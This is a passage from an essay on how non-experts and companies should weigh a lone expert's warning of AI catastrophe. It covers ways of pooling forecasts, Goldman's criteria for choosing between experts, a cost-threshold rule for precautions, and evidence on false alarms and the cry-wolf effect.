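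Disagreement about related questions can also strengthen the case for a consensus. In 1956 a panel of geneticists advising the American public on the dangers of radiation reported what they agreed on but withheld how much they disagreed about related matters, apparently for fear of losing authority. Dellsén, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, thinks such fears are misguided. Experts who agree too easily will tend to agree about everything, so if experts argue about most things but agree on one, they probably had good reason to.

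The argument holds only if experts whose consensus is justified are more likely to disagree on the related questions than experts whose consensus is not. If the chances are 60% and 20% respectively, discovering such disagreement triples the odds that the consensus is justified.

In the eight-week collaboration, the two sides disagreed enormously about the risk of extinction but agreed that very capable AI was likely this century. On Dellsén's reasoning, their disagreement about extinction makes that agreement more credible. His reasoning doesn't help settle the risk of extinction itself, because there is no consensus on it to strengthen.

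### Ninety-nine experts at 1% and one at 50%

A listener who isn't an expert has no estimate of their own worth including, so they need a way to combine the experts' estimates. Suppose 99 experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and one puts it at 50%. The median is 1% with or without the dissenter. Another method is to convert each probability *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), average the results and convert that average back to a probability.

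| Rule | If the dissenter's estimate is 50% | If the dissenter's estimate is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.49% | 1.98% |
| Median | 1% | 1% |
| Averaged log-odds | 1.05% | 1.10% |

The dissenter raises the mean by half but barely changes the other two. Whichever rule the listener chooses, one dissenter among a hundred experts can't make a small risk likely.

Averaging experts' log-odds gives a very confident optimist much more influence than averaging their probabilities does. If nine experts say 10% and a tenth says one in a billion, averaging the probabilities gives 9%, but averaging the log-odds gives 1.7%. This method sensibly limits an alarmist's influence, but it also lets an expert who says exactly zero make the result zero, whatever the others think.

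All three rules treat the 99 experts as independent sources. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they provide only as much information as about 3.3 independent experts, and a dissenter who is equally accurate and completely independent should get nearly a quarter of the total weight. That raises the weighted mean to 12.5%, but averaging the log-odds with the same weights raises the estimate to only 2.9%. Even in this case, which is close to the best one for the dissenter, the listener still has to choose between two very different answers.

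Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, argue that people should, where they can, combine their evidence rather than the probabilities they drew from it. In their example, two members of a hiring committee give a television developer a 70% and a 30% chance of making a successful show, which average to 50%. The first member has seen six successes and two failures. The second has seen two other successes and six failures, including the two the first member saw. Together they know of eight successes and six failures, which, starting from a neutral assumption, gives the developer a 56% chance. The average was too low because it counted the two shared failures twice.

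Experts have no past AI-caused extinctions to count, but they do have other evidence, and how far a dissenter should move a listener depends partly on whether the other experts have seen it. If one expert in 100 puts the risk of extinction at 50% because of a test result the other 99 have never seen, the 99 should look at the result and give new estimates before anyone averages them. If all 100 have seen it and only one is alarmed, the dissenter's estimate deserves less weight.

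### What a listener can check

Goldman lists five things that can help a layperson choose between rival experts: their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and how many other experts agree with each of them.

Laypeople usually can't judge a technical argument directly, but they can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps ignoring them, Goldman thinks that is some evidence of who knows more. He warns against being impressed by speed and polish, which a good debater can have without knowing the subject. A listener should therefore look up how the dissenter's best-informed opponents replied. Calling the warning a hoax, as Trump did, doesn't address the argument behind it.

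What the dissenter was in a position to know also matters. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he probably had a good view of how quickly the models were improving. He may have known less about the companies' safety work than Hubinger, who leads some of it. If a dissenter publishes the evidence, other experts can examine it, and the dissenter's word matters less. A listener who counts both the evidence and the dissenter's alarm about it may be counting the same evidence twice.

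Incentives can distort experts' conclusions without anyone lying. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have funded studies of more promising drugs, but a gap that large is still a reason to give less weight to good news from people who profit from it, including reassurances from AI companies. People who issue warnings can also gain fame, book sales or donations, and Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract money. That could apply to AI safety researchers as well as to the companies.

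Goldman thinks track records may be the best guide to which expert to trust. A layperson can't check a prediction of an eclipse in 2130 now, but anyone in the right place that day will be able to. Someone whose predictions keep coming true probably knows something, even if we can't follow the reasoning. Nobody has a track record on human extinction, but people have made predictions about how fast AI would improve, and the sceptical superforecasters did worse than the experts on those.

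*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether laypeople can reliably reach better-justified judgements by assessing rival experts. The worry is fair when listeners judge by debating skill and credentials, since both sides of the AI debate have plenty of each. Dated predictions are harder to fake, so a listener could ask the dissenter and a colleague who disagrees what they expect their company's next model to do in its safety tests, and write down both answers before the results come out.

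## When should people act on a warning that is probably wrong?

A precaution can be worth taking even if the warning behind it is probably wrong, as long as the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs its drawbacks. People reason this way when they insure a house they don't expect to burn down. Lone warnings about catastrophe are harder to handle, because nobody knows how often such warnings have been right and people who act on many false alarms may stop responding to later ones.

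### The action threshold

Suppose an engineer asks for a month's delay before a launch, to run more tests. Let *C* be the cost of the delay, *L* the loss if the system causes a catastrophe, *r* the fraction of that loss the delay would prevent on average, and *p* the probability of the catastrophe without the delay. The delay prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth its cost when

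*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

If the delay does 1 unit of harm, the catastrophe would do 1,000, and the tests would prevent a tenth of that, the threshold for delaying is a risk of 1 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. A manager who puts the risk at 0.5% expects the delay to prevent only half as much harm as it causes, and should launch. If the engineer's warning raises the manager's estimate to 1.5%, the manager should wait, even though he or she still sees a 98.5% chance of no catastrophe.

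A small change in belief can therefore matter more than a large one, depending on whether it crosses the threshold for acting. In the earlier example of 99 experts and one dissenter, the mean estimate was 1.49% and the median was 1%. A precaution with a threshold of 1.2% is worth taking if people use the mean, but not if they use the median. A warning that raises someone's estimate from 10% to 36% shouldn't affect their decision if the threshold is 1%, because they should have acted already.

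People can also agree on what to do while disagreeing about the risk. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If they agree on what a precaution costs and how well it works, both should accept it when its threshold is below 0.38% and reject it when its threshold is above 3%. Their disagreement matters only for precautions with thresholds between those two figures.

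People easily forget *r*, how much the precaution would help. Even someone certain that AI will cause a catastrophe should reject a precaution that wouldn't help. If one company's delay only lets a competitor launch a similar system first, *r* may be close to zero.

In philosophy of science, Richard Rudner similarly argued in 1953 that how sure we need to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be" (discussed in Biddle and Leuschner, 2015, *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*). For example, we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

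Volcanologists face the same decision with better data. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) estimated what would have happened if officials had acted on machine-learning forecasts of past eruptions. At Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, closing the trails whenever the forecast crossed a threshold would have reduced losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms, because closing a trail costs very little compared with dozens of deaths. However, the Ontake calculation covers a single eruption and assumes that hikers would have kept obeying the closures.

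A sound policy can also look wasteful for years. Mount Ruapehu in New Zealand had two minor eruptions and no casualties in 14 years. Ardid and colleagues found that precautions over that period would have cost more than doing nothing, but they still judged the precautions worthwhile because an eruption in the ski season could kill many people.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

The rule seems to let anyone justify anything by naming a large enough loss. If *L* is a trillion units instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to one in 100 billion. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

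One argument against acting on an extremely unlikely warning is that nobody can tell whether a precaution would help. Delaying a launch may have a one in 100 billion chance of saving humanity, but also a similar chance of dooming it, and the two cancel out. Another is that such a small probability is rarely believable, because the chance of a mistake in calculating it is much larger. The same problem applies to reassuring figures, so a company that calculates a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe probably shouldn't trust its calculation that far.

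These replies don't show that people should always follow expected values, and some people reasonably refuse to base decisions on tiny probabilities. But most forecasts about AI are much higher than that, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 260. The objection is more serious for a single decision, because the chance that one launch causes a catastrophe must be much lower than the chance that AI causes one this century.

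### Precautions that cause harm

In early 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. Hansen and Tickner describe in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* how President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole American population. The pandemic never came, but of the 40 million people vaccinated, roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, compared with fewer than one in a million among everyone else.

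The decision to vaccinate was still defensible. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have halved a loss of that size, it was worth $135 million as long as the probability of another such pandemic was above about 7%. Scientists believed at the time that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. But the programme and the lawsuits that followed eventually cost at least $220 million, which would raise the threshold to about 11%.

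The dissenter in this case, a member of the government's vaccine advisory committee, suggested the less drastic step of making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Stockpiling would have avoided the side effects, but the committee hardly discussed it. Opponents did have a reasonable objection, that distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill.

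To allow for such harm, we can add its expected size, *H*, to the cost:

*p* > (*C* + *H*) / (*rL*)

If the month's delay causes a loss of 1 unit and also gives a careless competitor an advantage that does 4 units of harm on average, the threshold for delaying rises from 1% to 5%. A manager who accepted the engineer's estimate of 1.5% should then launch.

Sometimes a milder precaution avoids most of the harm. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve cured meat, can form substances that cause cancer. A ban might have led to more botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning that nitrites prevent. American regulators instead required producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, and within a year the dangerous substances were undetectable in nearly all bacon. An AI company that can't accept a long delay may likewise be able to restrict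 what a system does without supervision.

### What happens when alarm pays

If a company is known to act on warnings, some people will issue them to get attention or to delay a rival's project. In the earlier example of online warnings, 1% of the insiders who weren't convinced of the danger posted one anyway, and a warning had a likelihood ratio of 2.6, so it raised a listener's estimate of the risk from 0.5% to 1.3%. If rewards for alarm raised the 1% to 10%, the ratio would fall to 1.2 and the listener's estimate would reach only 0.6%. With a threshold of 1%, the warning would no longer justify the precaution.

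Paying people to reach a particular conclusion is especially likely to cause this problem. Biddle and Leuschner discuss the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the UN climate panel's 2007 report. They expected the offer to attract skewed research, though they don't think it is always wrong to look for a particular result.

A company can protect itself by checking a warning before doing what the warner asks. At a risk of 0.5%, delaying the launch by a month isn't worth the cost of 1 unit. But a perfect test of whether the danger is real would be worth up to about 0.5 units, because the company could then delay only if the danger was real, and avoid a much larger loss. Actual tests are imperfect, so they are worth less, but many cost very little.

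### How often have lone warners been right?

People who argue for listening to dissenters often cite cases where the dissenter was right. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986 that cold weather could make the boosters' seals fail. Managers overruled him, and all seven astronauts died. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused for more than a year to approve thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, spent years telling American regulators that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud, and Madoff confessed in 2008.

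The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg also belongs on the list. In 1987 he began arguing that HIV does not cause AIDS, and he later blamed AIDS partly on the drugs used to treat it. Both claims were false. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took such views seriously and delayed treatment, which Harvard researchers estimated led to more than 330,000 deaths. Duesberg was a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, so a listener who judged these four by their credentials would have had no reason to trust him least.

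A better guide would have been how much harm acting on each warning would do if it were wrong. Postponing a shuttle launch until the weather warmed up would do little harm, as would making patients wait for another sedative. Denying AIDS patients the only effective drugs would do enormous harm unless Duesberg was right. Even someone who couldn't tell which warnings were true could have seen that acting on Boisjoly's required far less evidence than acting on Duesberg's.

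None of the three vindicated dissenters was quite alone. Other engineers supported Boisjoly, and colleagues helped Markopolos. Kelsey had the authority to refuse approval, so she didn't have to persuade a majority. Her first objection was that the evidence of safety was poor, which was reason enough to wait, whether or not she foresaw birth defects.

Remembered cases are a bad sample because disasters make their prophets famous. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 lone warners are right, and that the public remembers 15 of them but only ten of the 980 who are wrong. Sixty per cent of the warners people can name will have been right, though the true rate is 2%. (With a threshold of 1%, even 2% would be enough to justify a precaution.)

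People can also judge warners unfairly in hindsight. When a warning prompts action that prevents the disaster, it may look as if there was never any danger. And no collection of past cases could include a correct warning of human extinction that people ignored, because nobody would be left to record it.

To find the true rate, researchers would have to list warnings as people make them and then track how every one turns out. No such list appears to exist for lone warners.

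### The 88 alleged false alarms

The closest evidence comes from a 2013 European Environment Agency review, in which Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases where critics said regulators had overreacted. They found that only four were false alarms.

| Conclusion | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators had never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
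| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| It was a false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, and a maize disease that did much less damage than officials expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and no reason to avoid justified precautions.

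The review weakens the critics' case, since almost a third of the warnings they called false alarms were about real dangers. But it doesn't show that 95% of warnings are sound. Its cases are a sample of complaints about regulation, gathered through literature searches and interviews, and most came from a handful of works that accuse regulators of overreacting. Nobody knows how many warnings there were in total.

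The definition of a false alarm was also strict, requiring that regulators had acted and that there was at least "high confidence" that the activity was safe. A scare that never led to regulation could not count, however baseless it was, according to a critique on the Cambridge Network website. The clearest example is the MMR scare, which began in 1998 with a study of 12 children. Ten of the study's 13 authors later withdrew their support for its findings, and large studies found no link with autism, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated in the meantime. Even if we counted all 11 unregulated alarms as false, which would be too harsh for some of them, the total would be only 15 of the 88. But the unregulated alarms are the most relevant cases for lone warners, because most of their warnings never lead to regulation.

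The review also has a low threshold for calling a risk "real". Acid rain qualified because it had damaged some sensitive forests, although most American forests were not known to have been damaged. A risk can be real without being worth the cost of reducing it, and the review doesn't apply anything like the *C*/(*rL*) rule to the 28 real ones.

### Crying wolf

Anyone who follows the rule will have many false alarms. If a company delays a launch whenever the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and its estimates are accurate, 99 of every 100 delays will prove unnecessary. The people who put up with those delays may not take the next warning seriously.

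Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested how people respond to uncertain warnings in a game of 100 rounds. In each round, students either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. Some saw the exact probability of the loss, while others saw only a recommendation based on it. When the cost was 75 tokens, students with no forecast mostly took the risk. At that same cost, when the forecast implied that they should pay, students who saw the probability paid 88% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw only the recommendation.

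Across all versions of the game, each additional wrong forecast lowered the odds that students would later follow a recommendation to abandon their usual choice, by roughly 5% when they saw probabilities and 9% when they saw only recommendations. In a follow-up, explaining how the recommendations were worked out did little to make up for leaving out the probabilities.

In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice. False alarms made them moderately less willing to take precautions, and they were more likely to trust and follow warnings that came with a probability.

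An engineer who says there is a 2% chance of catastrophe will therefore probably keep more credibility than one who says the system must not launch, because the 2% estimate could still have been right if nothing happens. The comparison is loose, since the students learned within seconds whether each of 100 forecasts was correct, while a forecast about AI in the 2030s may go unresolved for a decade.

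Outside the laboratory, false alarms can greatly reduce compliance. The evacuation alarm in the American town of Carnation has gone off falsely so many times that the mayor now waits at the evacuation site and "nobody's coming up", according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. But *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving simulator studies in which people complied about equally often with more and less reliable warnings.

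People can discount a warning after uneventful experience, even if they have never heard a false alarm. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reviews evidence that warnings work less well on people who have already taken a rare risk and come to no harm. AI engineers have years of such experience. That experience is some evidence about the systems they have built, but much weaker evidence about more capable ones.

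The action threshold can account for lost compliance. If repeated alarms mean that only half of the staff carry out a precaution, halving its effectiveness, *r* halves and the threshold doubles from 1% to 2%. This is a reason to save disruptive precautions for the more probable dangers and deal with the others quietly, for instance with tests that don't require the whole company to stop work.

Taking a precaution can itself alarm people. In an experiment on electromagnetic fields, *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* found that people who read about precautionary measures felt more threatened, apparently because they took the measures as a sign of real danger. A second experiment did not clearly repeat this result, but people who read about a precaution had less trust in health protection. A company might therefore hesitate to act on an engineer's warning for fear of seeming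 to confirm it.

### Can dissent harm inquiry?

Some philosophers argue that dissent can do damage even if nobody acts on it, by wasting researchers' time and making them afraid to study certain subjects. Biddle and Leuschner describe how two critics, neither of them a climate scientist, attacked the climate scientist Michael Mann's graph of past temperatures. Other researchers soon found serious errors in the criticism, but a congressman still sent Mann a letter demanding his funding sources, computer code and research history. Mann had to take time away from science to get legal advice.

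Biddle and Leuschner propose that dissent from a hypothesis harms inquiry if four conditions all hold: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences; the dissenting research breaks established scientific standards; the research protects producers from risk at the public's expense; and the risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

People who warn about AI catastrophe would hardly ever meet the third condition, because they usually want producers to bear more of the cost so that the public faces less danger. A company that funds shoddy research to cast doubt on a well-established danger fits the conditions better.

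But the MMR scare shows that someone who raises an alarm can also do harm with bad research. In *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann use vaccine scares and the denial that HIV causes AIDS to criticise Biddle and Leuschner's account of harmful dissent. Both went against the interests of drug companies, so a test for research that favours industry misses two of the clearest cases of harmful dissent. They add that the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, since one group regards as a signal what another discards as noise. Biddle and Leuschner claimed only that their conditions are sufficient, so the missed cases don't refute their account, but they do make it much less useful.

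Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, tries to repair an earlier test for inappropriate dissent by asking whether the dissent would distribute the risks of error unfairly, whoever benefits. This is hard to apply to the dispute over HIV, because each side thought the other's policy would kill patients. Miller therefore suggests adopting the view that is more likely to rest on knowledge. That works for HIV, where the evidence is overwhelming, but with AI catastrophe it mostly returns us to the question of which experts to believe.

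The two sides also disagree about how to respond to harmful dissent. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann call it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to policy. Nash, in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, replies that leaving harmful dissent alone can be misguided and dangerous too. The case for leaving dissent alone seems stronger for AI than for climate science. Climate scientists had a well-supported consensus to defend, whereas AI researchers disagree so widely about catastrophe that nobody can confidently say which dissent obscures the truth.

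### Protecting dissenters without paying for alarm

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a silenced opinion may be true or partly true, and that even if it is false, people who never have to answer it will forget the reasons for their own view. Mill's argument is about letting people speak, and a company can keep listening to a dissenter without postponing every decision until the disagreement is settled.

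The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Conformity and Dissent* (2002) that people who follow others often keep what they know to themselves, which deprives everyone else of information. In *Why Societies Need Dissent*, he writes that dissenters supply this information but often suffer for it. An engineer who reveals a dangerous flaw may lose their job, while most of those who benefit are strangers. If people consider only the consequences for themselves, too few will dissent.

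A company can protect dissenters from punishment without rewarding them for raising an alarm. A rule that nobody loses their job or shares for raising a concern in good faith gives people one less reason to stay silent, and it offers little to someone who only wants attention. The rule may still encourage a few frivolous warnings, which is another reason to start with inexpensive checks.

Protecting insiders who speak out also makes the silence of other insiders more reassuring, because listeners know those insiders were free to speak. A company that is confident in its systems therefore has a selfish reason to let its staff criticise those systems in public.
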